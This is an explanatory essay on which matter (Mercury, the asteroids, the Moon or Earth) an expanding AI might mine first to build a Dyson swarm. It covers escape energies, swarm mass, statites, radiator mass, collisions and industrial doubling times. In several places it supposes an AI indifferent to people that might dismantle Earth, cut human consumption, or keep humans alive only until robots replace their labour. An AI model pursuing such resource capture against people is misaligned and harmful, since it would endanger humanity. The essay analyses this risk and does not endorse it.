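# Mercury, asteroids or Earth: which matter a fast-expanding AI would use first to build around the Sun

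## Dyson swarms, self-copying factories and the question of what to mine

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. A swarm around the Sun could draw on up to 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Building it would require raw material in planetary amounts. The main candidate sources in the solar system are Earth, the Moon, the asteroids and the other rocky planets, of which Mercury gets the most attention.

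The choice matters in the debate on AI risk because an AI with fast-growing industry and no regard for people might treat Earth as one more source of feedstock. Which source it used first bears on whether it would consume Earth, and how soon. (Leaving Earth's matter alone might not be enough to save anyone, since a swarm made from other bodies could still block the sunlight.)

### Dyson's proposal

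The idea entered the scientific literature in 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that astronomers look for alien civilisations by their waste heat. Energy ends up as heat after it is used, and that heat has to be radiated into space. Dyson argued that a civilisation that kept growing would eventually surround its star. From far away, the surrounded star would look like a dark object about the size of Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin (roughly −70 to 30 °C), glowing in the infrared.

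To show that this was not absurd, Dyson did the calculations for our own solar system, with Jupiter as the raw material. An industry growing at 1 per cent a year becomes 10¹² times larger in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would take about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun puts out in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's matter would form a layer two or three metres thick, with a mass of two tonnes per square metre. Dyson wanted that thickness because he meant the layer to be habitable. A swarm that only collects energy can be far thinner, so later writers propose using Mercury instead, which has less than a five-thousandth of Jupiter's mass.

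In his 1960 paper, Dyson wrote of a "spherical shell", and many readers pictured a solid structure enclosing a star. The astronomer Jason Wright (2020) recounts in a review that Dyson, replying within months to letters about the paper, said a solid shell would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson said the solid version persisted because of science fiction writers.

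A solid shell around a star would not stay in place. The star's gravitational pulls on the different parts of a uniform hollow sphere cancel out wherever the star is inside it, so nothing holds the star at the centre, and any outside nudge sets the shell drifting towards a collision with it. Light pressing on the inner surface does not help, because, as Wright shows, a closed surface that catches all the light gets no net push from it, whatever its shape.

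The shell also cannot hold itself up. A collector needs hardly any strength because it is in orbit around the Sun, but a complete shell cannot orbit. Even if it spins, its poles get no support. It therefore has to bear its own weight by compression, like a dome, and thin domes buckle. Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick with the density of water would need a material about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, a form of carbon and the strongest material known.

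*Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025) describes a case in which a shell stays in place, when it encloses the smaller of two masses that orbit each other, but the Sun has no heavier companion. The same paper speculates that motors all over a shell might sense and cancel buckling as it began. Even without buckling, the shell would need about seven times graphene's strength-to-weight ratio. Wright argues that a shell propped up in such ways has no obvious mechanical advantage over a swarm.

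In *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how far a civilisation could spread through the universe, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) list the main problems with a swarm: the collectors must avoid hitting each other, they will sometimes shade each other, and some light will always slip through. They regard none of these as serious. A swarm can be built from a small amount of ordinary material because there are no large forces running through it.

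In 1966 Dyson returned to the supply of matter and proposed taking a planet apart by spinning it. Robert Freitas describes the steps in *Xenology* (1979). Engineers would lay conducting windings along the planet's lines of latitude and run a current through them to produce a magnetic field. A stream of orbiting generators would then pass through the field, each transferring some of its orbital momentum to the planet's spin. Once a planet like Earth rotates in about 100 minutes, material at its equator is about to lift off, and further spinning removes the rest. Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres* puts the time needed to spin up a planet like Jupiter at tens of thousands of years.

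Dyson meant this to show that physics permits it. "I wasn't advocating that", he said in a 1998 interview. It is poorly suited to fast growth because the builders must spin up the whole planet before they get any material. Later schemes launch matter from the surface a little at a time, for example with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches material without rockets. The first loads can then be made into solar collectors that power further launches.

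### Machines that copy themselves

That kind of growth needs machines that make more machines. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine needs a plan of itself, and that plan seems to need to include the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one description twice. A constructor follows the description to build the new machine, and then a copier duplicates the description without interpreting it and puts the duplicate inside. Living cells use their DNA in much the same way.

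Arthur Burks published an edited version of this work in 1966. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1970 lecture in which Dyson developed the idea. One of his thought experiments was a desert machine that builds itself mainly from the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rock and generates electricity from sunlight. Its descendants could supply a hundred times the power output of the United States. Dyson argued that solar power was expensive because it needed so much capital, whereas a machine that makes its own successors needs only a prototype, some land and sunshine.

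By 1980, NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory. That year, Freitas designed a self-copying space probe whose copying unit weighed 500 tonnes and would have taken 500 years to reproduce, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit and assume 30 grams for the copying unit of their own probes, excluding the rocket that carries it. To support such a small mass, they cite the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and uses solar power to grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The gap between the two masses shows how little anyone knows about the eventual hardware. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what machines known physics allows before anyone can build them. They concede that it is much easier to show that a device is possible than to estimate when or how it could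 exist.

For the arithmetic of growth, though, the size of the first machines hardly matters. Call the first set of machines at a site the seed, and the time the industry takes to double its own productive capacity the doubling time. If mass and capacity grow together, then

number of doublings = log₂(final mass / starting mass)

For a seed of 100 tonnes, or 10⁵ kg, to turn half of Mercury, 1.65 × 10²³ kg, into machines and collectors, its mass must grow by a factor of 1.65 × 10¹⁸, which takes about 60 doublings. A 500-tonne seed needs 58 doublings and a 30-gram seed, almost 17 million times lighter, needs only 24 more.

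How long the work takes depends on the doubling time. Sixty doublings take five years at one a month, 60 years at one a year, and 30,000 years at the 500 years per doubling of Freitas's probe. Dyson's figure for growth at 1 per cent a year follows the same arithmetic, since a factor of 10¹² is 40 doublings of 70 years each. Anyone who gives a date for a finished swarm, such as Armstrong and Sandberg with their 31 years for dismantling Mercury, is therefore also making a claim about doubling time.

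With exponential growth, nearly all of the work also happens near the end. The industry has only about a thousandth of its final mass when ten doublings remain. An obstacle that appears late therefore affects almost the entire project, and early success is weak evidence that the pace will hold.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which requires energy, cooling and accessible ore to keep up with the growing number of machines. It also assumes that the industry can make all its own parts. The share it can make from local matter is called its closure. If even one millionth of the final mass had to come from elsewhere, the imports would weigh 165 trillion tonnes.

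### The energy needed to get matter off each body

Lifting a kilogram of feedstock from a body's surface out of its gravity takes a minimum amount of energy, called the escape energy. It equals GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the body's mass and R its radius, or half the square of the escape speed.

A body's binding energy is the least energy needed to take it apart against its own gravity. It is less than the body's mass times the escape energy per kilogram, because the pull weakens as matter leaves. For a sphere of uniform density it is 3GM²/5R, so removing the average kilogram takes three fifths of the energy needed for the first. For Mercury, this gives 9.0 megajoules (MJ) for the first kilogram and an average of 5.4 MJ.

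| Body | Mass (kg) | Escape speed (km/s) | Escape energy (MJ/kg) | Binding energy (J) | Sunlight (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 11.2 | 63 | 2.5 × 10³² | 1,361 |
| Venus | 4.87 × 10²⁴ | 10.4 | 54 | 1.6 × 10³² | 2,601 |
| Mars | 6.42 × 10²³ | 5.0 | 12.6 | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 586 |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 4.25 | 9.0 | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 9,083 |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,361 |
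| Ceres | 9.39 × 10²⁰ | 0.52 | 0.13 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | about 178 |
| Whole asteroid belt | 2.39 × 10²¹ | 0.52 or less | 0.13 or less | about 10²⁶ | about 127 to 321 |

The planets' masses, radii and sunlight come from NSSDC's *Planetary Fact Sheets*, NASA's reference tables, and the Moon's mass and radius from UFRGS's *Sun, Planet and Satellite Data*. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (2026) gives the masses of the asteroid belt and Ceres, its largest asteroid. The energies, except Earth's, come from the formulas above, with a radius of 470 km for Ceres. The uniform formula gives 2.2 × 10³² joules for Earth, but its dense core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10³². The sunlight values apply above any atmosphere, so less reaches the surface of Venus, which lies under 92 bars of gas at 737 kelvin.

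The Sun emits enough energy to take Mercury apart in 78 minutes and Earth in about a week, but a builder could use all of that output only once the swarm was complete. Until then it would have only what its existing panels collected, so local sunlight matters as much as gravity. To collect the energy needed to lift one kilogram to escape, a perfect one-square-metre collector would take about 13 minutes at Ceres, 17 minutes at Mercury, 35 minutes on the Moon and 13 hours at Earth. Real machines would take many times longer. Escaping Mercury takes nearly 70 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping Ceres, but Mercury's stronger sunlight makes up for almost all of the difference.

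The main limitation of the asteroids is their small total mass. The whole belt has 0.7 per cent of Mercury's mass and about 3 per cent of the Moon's, and Ceres makes up 39 per cent of the belt. Astronomers estimate the belt's mass from its gravitational pull on Mars and the other inner planets. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* puts the uncertainty at 20 per cent, which is far too small to close the gap with Mercury or the Moon. Older estimates are less trustworthy, and *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (2018) notes that one from 1990 was a gross overestimate.

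Escaping a body's gravity also accounts for only part of the energy needed. Rock has to be turned into metal, glass and electronics, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that breaking its chemical bonds takes an amount of energy comparable to lifting it off Mercury. Lifting material off the Moon or Ceres takes much less energy, so refining it would take more energy than lifting it. Material that has just escaped from Ceres is also still in the asteroid belt, on an orbit much like that of Ceres, and has yet to travel to the swarm.

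## Working out how much material a swarm needs

A swarm's collectors amount to a thin layer around the Sun, so its mass is an area multiplied by a weight per square metre:

mass = 4πR² × areal density × share of the sphere covered

R is the distance from the Sun, and areal density is a collector's mass per square metre. Proposed areal densities run from about one gram per square metre to two tonnes per square metre for Dyson's habitable layer, so the formula can give a total mass anywhere from a small part of one asteroid to the whole of Jupiter.

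Armstrong and Sandberg place their collectors at Mercury's distance, where a sphere around the Sun has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. They assume that half of Mercury's mass becomes reflecting surface, which gives 3.92 kg per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. This shows that half of Mercury would be enough, but not that a swarm needs that much. Armstrong and Sandberg call half a millimetre "ample" and expect the real collectors to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts. An iron film that thin weighs 7.9 grams per square metre, about a five-hundredth of the mass they assume.

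At 100 grams per square metre, the same sphere takes 4.2 × 10²¹ kg, which is 1.3 per cent of Mercury's mass but nearly twice the mass of the asteroid belt. At one gram per square metre, it takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ kg, or 4.5 per cent of the mass of Ceres. The table below gives the heaviest complete swarm each body could supply if every kilogram went into collectors.

| Body | Heaviest swarm at Mercury's distance (per m²) | Heaviest swarm at Earth's distance (per m²) |
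|---|---|---|
| Earth | 142 kg | 21 kg |
| Mars | 15 kg | 2.3 kg |
| Mercury | 7.8 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Moon | 1.7 kg | 260 g |
| Whole asteroid belt | 57 g | 8.5 g |
| Ceres | 22 g | 3.3 g |

Kitchen foil weighs about 40 grams per square metre, and the asteroid belt has just about enough material to surround the Sun with a layer of that weight at Mercury's distance. A much heavier layer would need material from the Moon or a planet. At 100 grams per square metre, the layer would take 6 per cent of the Moon's mass.

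Only the giant planets contain enough material for the heaviest swarms. In *Ground to Dust*, a study of how abandoned swarms break up, Lacki (2025) calculates that a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, with a tonne of material per square metre, would weigh as much as 47 Earths.

### Distance, and what it costs to keep solar cells cool

A complete sphere catches all of the Sun's light at any distance. At Mercury's distance it needs less than a sixth of the surface it would need at Earth's, so a builder short of material has good reason to build closer in. Heat limits how close the sphere can be. A complete black sphere has to radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer face, so its temperature would be about 390 kelvin (120 °C) at Earth's distance and 630 kelvin (360 °C) at Mercury's. Good mirrors stay cooler because they absorb little light, but solar cells have to absorb it,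 and they lose efficiency as they warm.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) applies this to a sphere made of silicon cells. According to the trade outlet pv magazine, a complete sphere at Earth's distance would run at around 400 kelvin and could turn at most 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity. Peters's worked example is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance, placed there partly to protect Earth's climate. It covers 22 per cent of the sky around the Sun, contains 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon and delivers 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, or 4 per cent of the Sun's output. A complete sphere at that distance would run at about 275 kelvin, by the same scaling that gives 400 kelvin at Earth's distance. A partial one would run colder because it could radiate from both faces.

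Those figures imply 0.46 kg of silicon per square metre, a layer 0.2 mm thick, which is about the thickness of the wafers in ordinary solar panels. Most of the swarm's mass is due to its distance from the Sun. At Mercury's distance, cells of the same thickness covering the same share of the sphere would have a thirtieth of the mass.

Peters's swarm would need a mass of silicon equal to 39 per cent of Mercury's mass, which is probably more silicon than the planet contains. Armstrong and Sandberg describe Mercury as 70 per cent metal and 30 per cent silicate rock, and Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, lists silicon as 29 per cent of the crust by weight. On those figures, Mercury's rock holds about 3 × 10²² kg of silicon, less than a quarter of what Peters needs, and the metal core would have to be nearly half silicon to make up the rest. Even if all of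 Mars were as rich in silicon as Smith says its crust is (23 per cent), the swarm would need almost nine tenths of its silicon. Peters told pv magazine that one could imagine several routes to enough material. Among the rocky planets, though, only Venus and Earth hold that much silicon with a comfortable margin, so this design would give an AI more reason to use Earth than the swarm's total mass suggests. Thinner cells, or cells that tolerate heat and can sit closer to the Sun, would remove the problem.

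Smith's own design shows how much the third term in the formula, the share of the sphere covered, can matter. In it, 5.5 billion mirror satellites built on Mars reflect sunlight to power stations on the Martian surface, which beam the power to Earth. Smith prefers Mars to Mercury mainly because Mars is cooler and easier to reach. The target is 18.35 terawatts, the world's power consumption in 2019. That is about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, so little that many people would not call the design a Dyson swarm.

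The paper's numbers should be used with care. Its abstract gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77 per cent "of the Sun's" output, which would be more than a hundred billion times the target if read literally. The percentages make sense only as the share of the light falling on the mirrors that arrives as usable power. Smith also rejects Earth as a source, partly because of a calculation that a swarm one centimetre thick would take 2.9 metres off the height of all its land. But the calculation uses a swarm area of only 13,500 square kilometres. At one centimetre thick, that is 0.135 cubic kilometres of material, which would lower Earth's land by about a thousandth of a millimetre. Smith also puts Mars at 1.88 times Earth's distance from the Sun, but 1.88 is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct distance is 1.52 times Earth's, so the paper understates Martian sunlight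 by a third.

With these corrections, an asteroid about seven kilometres across would supply enough material for Smith's swarm, even at the lowest of the stated efficiencies and a very heavy 100 kg per square metre. Mars may be a convenient place to build a swarm like this, but the design is little help in working out where the material for a complete swarm would come from.

### Foils that sunlight can hold up

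Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. If a foil is light enough, the push cancels the Sun's gravity and the foil stays in place without orbiting. Engineers call such an object a statite.

The limit takes only a few steps to derive. At a distance r, sunlight carries L/4πr² watts per square metre, where L is the Sun's total output. Dividing by the speed of light, c, gives the pressure on a surface that absorbs the light. A perfect mirror facing the Sun sends the light straight back and so feels twice that pressure, L/2πcr². Gravity pulls on each square metre of foil with a force of GMσ/r², where M is the Sun's mass and σ the foil's areal density. Setting the two equal makes r² cancel:

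σ = L / (2πGMc) ≈ 1.5 grams per square metre

The limit is therefore the same at every distance from the Sun, apart from small corrections very close in. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, uses the same formula. An online explainer, *dyson spheres*, calculates the limit as 1.53 grams and notes that other sources give half as much. The smaller figure, 0.77 grams, is right for a black foil, which absorbs the light and so gets only one push from it.

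The smaller figure often applies to a swarm that has to produce power. A mirror reaches 1.5 grams only by reflecting light straight back at the Sun, where it is of no use. If the mirror tilts by 45 degrees to send the light sideways to a converter, the outward push falls to about 35 per cent of the maximum, and the light pushes the mirror sideways just as hard.

An iron sheet at 1.5 grams per square metre is only 0.0002 mm thick, and an aluminium one 0.0006 mm. The film that Armstrong and Sandberg expect is five times too heavy for sunlight to hold up, but it can orbit instead. Enough of it to cover a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg without struts, about a third as much as Ceres. So as long as the foil is thin, a builder doesn't need Mercury's material, even without using statites.

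Statites are also hard to keep in place. Gravity and light pressure weaken at the same rate with distance, so nothing pulls a displaced foil back. McInnes shows that a static swarm is unstable in general, though a dense enough cloud of reflectors could in principle stabilise itself. A foil that tilts loses lift and, having no orbital speed, starts to fall towards the Sun. Lacki adds that the Sun's slow brightening would push statites that did not adjust out of the solar system within about 100,000 years. Steering the foils would largely solve these problems.

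One of the Mercury design's two authors, probably Sandberg, now favours foils of this kind. Replying to criticism of the paper online, he wrote that they cut the material needed by many orders of magnitude, so "Mercury is safe" and the biggest asteroids are enough. He is right about the foil itself. Going from 3.92 kg to 1.5 grams per square metre cuts the mass about 2,600-fold, and the complete sphere then weighs 7 per cent of Ceres. But in the same reply he said that he had also come to favour solar thermal conversion, which uses sunlight as heat to drive engines, and the engines and their radiators would add mass.

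### Engines, radiators and computers

Foil only catches the light. Other equipment has to turn the light into electricity, shed the waste heat and use the power. The mass of that equipment depends mostly on how much power it handles and the temperature it runs at, so using thinner foil or building a smaller sphere doesn't make it much lighter.

Shubov (2021) gathers figures for such equipment in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*. Turbines driven by potassium vapour weigh 4 to 5 kg per kilowatt and turn about 14 to 17 per cent of the heat they receive into work. The generators in most power plants weigh around 2 kg per kilowatt. Radiators weigh 2.5 to 4 kg for each kilowatt of heat they shed, or 1 kg in the lightest design.

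At the lowest of these figures, a swarm that captured the Sun's whole output would need about twice the mass of Mercury, even if its foil weighed nothing. If the engines turn one seventh of the heat into electricity, the radiators have to shed the other six sevenths, or 3.3 × 10²³ kilowatts. At 1 kg per kilowatt, the radiators weigh 3.3 × 10²³ kg, which is the mass of Mercury. The turbines and generators weigh about as much again.

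Shubov's figures describe machines that people have built or designed for power stations of a few megawatts, and an advanced industry would presumably do far better. For the whole asteroid belt to supply enough material, the engines, generators and radiators together would have to be about 270 times lighter per kilowatt than in this calculation. For Ceres alone to be enough, they would have to be about 700 times lighter. That may be possible, since a bare sheet of foil can radiate a great deal of heat for its weight, but the pipes, fluid and pumps that carry heat to the foil add weight. Whether Mercury is safe therefore depends on how light this machinery can become, as well as on the foil.

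Shubov's own design has a similar problem. It is a colony on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or in the asteroid belt that makes nearly all of its own parts, while people run it and Earth supplies the most complicated machinery. After about 50 doublings it would have 10²² kg of structure and machinery, homes for 10 quadrillion people and 3 × 10²⁴ watts of electric power. Its mass would be four times that of the asteroid belt, and its power less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output. Even so, this allows only 3.3 kg per kilowatt for everything, including homes, whereas the lightest complete power stations in the paper weigh 11 kg per kilowatt. Those stations are nuclear. A solar one would save the weight of the reactor, but it would still have to take up only a small part of the 3.3 kg.

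Solar cells avoid much of this, because a panel sheds heat from its own surface and needs no turbine. Covering the whole sphere at Mercury's distance with panels as heavy per square metre as Peters's would take about 2 × 10²² kg, or 6 per cent of the planet's mass, plus the wiring and transmitters. This assumes that cells can be made to work well at around 300 °C.

The swarm also needs equipment that uses the power, which for an AI would mostly be computers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts. If every kilowatt ran one kilogram of hardware, the computers would weigh nearly 40 per cent as much as Mercury. Nobody knows how much hardware each kilowatt will run in future, and the total mass is proportional to that figure. The computers would also need radiators, probably larger ones than the turbines need. Shubov notes that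 a radiator's mass is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator at 77 °C must be ten times as heavy as one at 350 °C to shed the same heat.

A builder might not stop at the asteroids, even though the foil needed to catch the Sun's light takes so little material. The foil is only the minimum, and a builder who wanted more computers could use every further kilogram.

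### Replacing what collisions destroy

A swarm also needs spare parts because its collectors can collide. To cover the whole sphere, they need orbits tilted at every angle, and any two circular orbits of the same size cross at two points. Lacki estimates that an unsteered collector would have its first collision after roughly the orbital period divided by the share of the sphere that the swarm covers, adjusted for the swarm's thickness and the collectors' shape. For a complete swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months.

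The swarm would be destroyed much sooner than that, because debris causes most of the damage. At tens of kilometres per second, even small fragments gouge material out of the collectors they hit, and some of the pieces thrown off are large enough to shatter another collector. In Lacki's simulations, this chain reaction destroys the swarm in a little over two days. The model is simple and treats the swarm as one evenly mixed cloud, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the swarm would be short-lived even if the figure were far too low.

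Builders would choose an orderly arrangement over scattering collectors at random. Lacki describes one made of nested rings, each at a slightly different distance from the Sun, with the tilt changing gradually from one ring to the next. This works as long as the rings stay narrow, but they would widen if left alone. Over about 150,000 years, Jupiter's gravity would stretch the steeply tilted orbits at Earth's distance until they crossed the others. In a dense swarm, much smaller disturbances might be enough to make orbits cross.

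Making the collectors thinner does not delay the first collision, because the estimated time depends on their area, not their mass. At Mercury's distance an orbit takes 88 days, so collisions would happen about four times as often as at Earth's distance, and at higher speeds. The position that saves the most material therefore also requires the most reliable steering.

Statites, which are foils held up by the pressure of sunlight, can avoid crossing orbits. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calls McInnes's version "elegant" because the foils can float above the Sun's poles without crossing the path of anything else in the swarm. The foils must keep their angle and reflectivity to stay in place, and Lacki warns that wear affecting either might upset the balance.

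A working swarm would steer its collectors and recycle the wreckage of those that failed. Lacki points out that recycling would still lose some material, because sunlight blows the finest dust, with grains around a thousandth of a millimetre across, out of the solar system. Mining would have to replace it. Lacki gives no rate, but if a swarm lost, for example, a thousandth of its mass each year, it would have to replace its whole mass every thousand years. For a swarm at Mercury's distance with 100 grams of material per square metre, that is 1.8 times the mass of the asteroid belt. A builder planning far ahead might therefore want a larger reserve of raw material than the first construction required.

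Lacki also raises the possibility that a builder might remove planets just because they disturb the swarm's orbits, even if it didn't need their material. Dismantling a rocky planet takes less energy than throwing it out of the solar system. This seems a weak reason to dismantle Earth, at least early on, because the disturbances build up over hundreds of thousands of years, steering can correct them, and Jupiter causes more of them than Earth does at most distances.

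### The elements needed in bulk

Mirrors and structure need a common metal, most obviously iron, aluminium or magnesium. Smith's mirrors use one or more of the three, under a thin coating of titanium dioxide and silicon dioxide that raises their reflectivity. Solar cells need silicon, and glass needs silicon and oxygen. Rocky planets have plenty of all these elements, though some can be hard to reach. Mercury is mostly iron, but nearly all the iron is in the core, and Smith puts the crust at 1 per cent iron. Shubov gives the planet's surface material as 8 to 17 per cent magnesium and 5 to 10 per cent aluminium. The first collectors made there would probably use magnesium and aluminium, with iron following once the digging got deep enough.

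The energy needed also depends on the metal. Shubov puts the electricity for simple aluminium smelting at 80 megajoules per kilogram, nearly nine times the energy needed to lift the same kilogram off Mercury. Iron usually takes less energy to extract, and some asteroids contain it already in metallic form.

The usual way of making silicon for solar cells also requires carbon, and the finished cells need traces of boron and phosphorus. Smith notes that boron and phosphorus are scarce on Mars and that nearly all of the accessible carbon there is carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Mercury is a better source of carbon because graphite makes up 1 to 3 per cent of its surface material.

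## Starting on Earth: how fast industry could grow and where heat stops it

An AI building a swarm would have to start with existing industry, nearly all of which is on Earth. The world economy, including the people who work in it, is a self-replicating industry. It has complete closure, meaning that it mines, refines and manufactures everything it needs to make more of itself. No seed sent into space could match that at the start.

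Earth's raw materials are also unusually easy to use. Over billions of years, moving water and other geological processes have concentrated metals into ores. Iron ore contains 30 to 65 per cent iron. Copper mines now work rock with only about 0.5 per cent copper, but ordinary rock contains far less. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper is scattered through the crystals of other minerals instead of forming its own mineral grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Water cools machinery and takes part in much of industrial chemistry. Coal, oil and gas supply carbon for plastics and smelting, and they can also be burned as fuel because the air contains free oxygen. A factory on the Moon would lack most of these advantages.

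### About a year per doubling with today's methods

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of how fast this industry could grow without human workers. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The essay summarizes a longer series of online posts that sets out his calculations in four parts.

He starts from input-output tables, in which the US government lists what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry holds. For a single industry that made nothing but more of itself, the fastest possible growth would be

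growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out capital) / capital

Real industries depend on each other, since steelworks need machinery and machinery is made from steel. They can all grow together only up to a certain rate, and only one mix of industries achieves it. Von Neumann found a way to calculate that rate.

Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, which the economy also has to build. These are cheap by industrial standards. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth would slow only a little, because most of the capital is in power stations, factories and heavy machinery.

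If factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, this economy would double in just under 11 months. Binder then allows for poorer ores, the extra cost of replacing fossil fuels, and construction delays averaging six months for buildings and one month for equipment. With these allowances, the doubling time is 1.2 years, or nine months if every plant runs every hour of the week. These figures assume the economy reinvests everything. If it reinvested half, it would double about every 20 months.

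Today's economy takes decades to double because extra factories are useless without extra people to work in them. About four fifths of its output goes to consumption, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An AI building a swarm would have a use for every machine. Some readers of the series doubted that anyone would want so many more goods, but that objection may apply to an economy that serves consumers.

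The existing mix of industries is badly suited to this kind of growth, with too many shops and houses and too few machine tools. In the second part of the series, Binder models the shift to a more suitable mix while keeping people's consumption at its present level. In a simple version of the model, the size of the initial effort matters little. Putting 13 per cent of national income into automated industry each year doubles the economy in about five years, while putting in 0.1 per cent takes about twelve.

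In the detailed version, electricity generation expands the slowest of the essential industries, taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. After the first few doublings, the economy has nearly reached the best mix and grows at close to its maximum rate.

An AI that did not care about people could also cut their consumption. Binder's model excludes this, but two of its results suggest that the gain would be limited. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output makes no difference, because the industries that make machines cannot expand faster. Breaking up existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, partly because much of the country's $50 trillion of capital is housing, which is of little use in a factory.

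Binder expects that employers could take on more factory workers during the early boom, when robots are still scarce. In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the process in three stages. AI first directs human labour, then robots and automated factories take over the physical work, and finally nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things from individual molecules, replaces those robots and factories. Binder's one-year doubling applies to the second stage and agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for it. An AI that still depended on human labour would have a practical reason to keep people alive, but that reason would weaken as more robots were built.

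### Solar film and doubling times of weeks

Binder treats a doubling time of one year as a starting point, since the estimate assumes the machines of 2017. In the third part of the series, he keeps the same technology but removes equipment that only human workers need, such as what keeps them safe and comfortable. This cuts the doubling time to about seven months. Powering everything from ordinary solar farms raises it to about 17 months, because those farms take so much energy and equipment to build.

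The quantity that matters here is the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to deliver the energy that was spent on making it. A panel that takes 100 MJ to make and delivers 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels can grow by at most a tenth of itself per day, which gives

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

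or about seven days in this example. Today's solar panels take around a year to pay back their energy. Most of their material is there to protect them outdoors for decades, and that is wasted on an industry that doubles every few weeks, since most of its panels will be new at any given time.

In the fourth part, Binder therefore designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that machines unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples, and it weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Inside are two layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Nearly everything else in the panel protects these layers. A square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

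A power system that carries electricity 1,000 km and supplies factories at night needs cables, pylons and converters that take nearly four times as much energy to make as the solar film. For storage, Binder chooses batteries that run on iron ore and air, since the ore is almost free. The complete system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Without storage or long-distance cables, it would take 1.7 days.

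Two further costs slow the growth. One is the energy embodied in the factories that make the system. An aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy to build as it embodies in its metal over 16 days of work. Spread over decades of production, that is negligible, but an industry that doubles every two weeks has to recover the cost from machines that are on average less than three weeks old. Binder combines the two terms in one equation for the growth rate λ:

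λT + λ²K = 1

T is the payback time of 10.4 days. K is a sum over all the processes, in which each contributes the days of payback it accounts for multiplied by the days its machinery takes to process as much energy as was used to build that machinery. For this system K is 154 days². Solving for λ gives growth of 5.4 per cent a day and a doubling time of 13 days, compared with seven days if the machinery took no energy to build.

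Delay also slows growth. A builder has to spend energy on aluminium, plastic and copper before the panels that use them produce anything, and in a fast-growing industry that energy could have been making other panels. Energy spent t days before the panels start producing counts as e^(λt) times as much. Most delays in Binder's design last only a day or two, much of it spent waiting for sunrise after laying a field of film. These delays and the time needed to build the factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across his designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend as much as twelve days in transit at every step.

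These are the shortest doubling times that the energy supply allows, and other industries might well be slower. The design also depends on unproven parts. Nobody makes this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale, and researchers have run the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, but it would need to last a year. Binder used the AI model Claude to size the lightest workable plants. Most would recover the energy used to build them between one and six times as fast as similar plants do now. A couple would be slower, but the delivery vehicles would be 19 times as fast. This estimate is less secure than the one-year doubling, which is based on existing factories.

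Minerals would become a problem after a few doublings. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both used in the perovskite, would run out before the film supplied 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and cells without caesium should be possible. Tin reserves would run out at around 500 terawatts. Covering all the land on Earth with the film would yield about 6,000 terawatts.

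By Binder's own figures, known copper resources would run out when film covered a little over a quarter of the land, although he writes that copper would run short only once film covered most of it. The system uses 884 million tonnes of copper per petawatt, so the known resources of about 1.5 billion tonnes would be enough for 1.7 PW. Estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 to 6 billion tonnes, roughly what covering all the land would require. Aluminium is abundant in Earth's crust and can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires would be thicker and weigh half as much. A copper shortage would therefore probably force changes to the design without stopping the growth.

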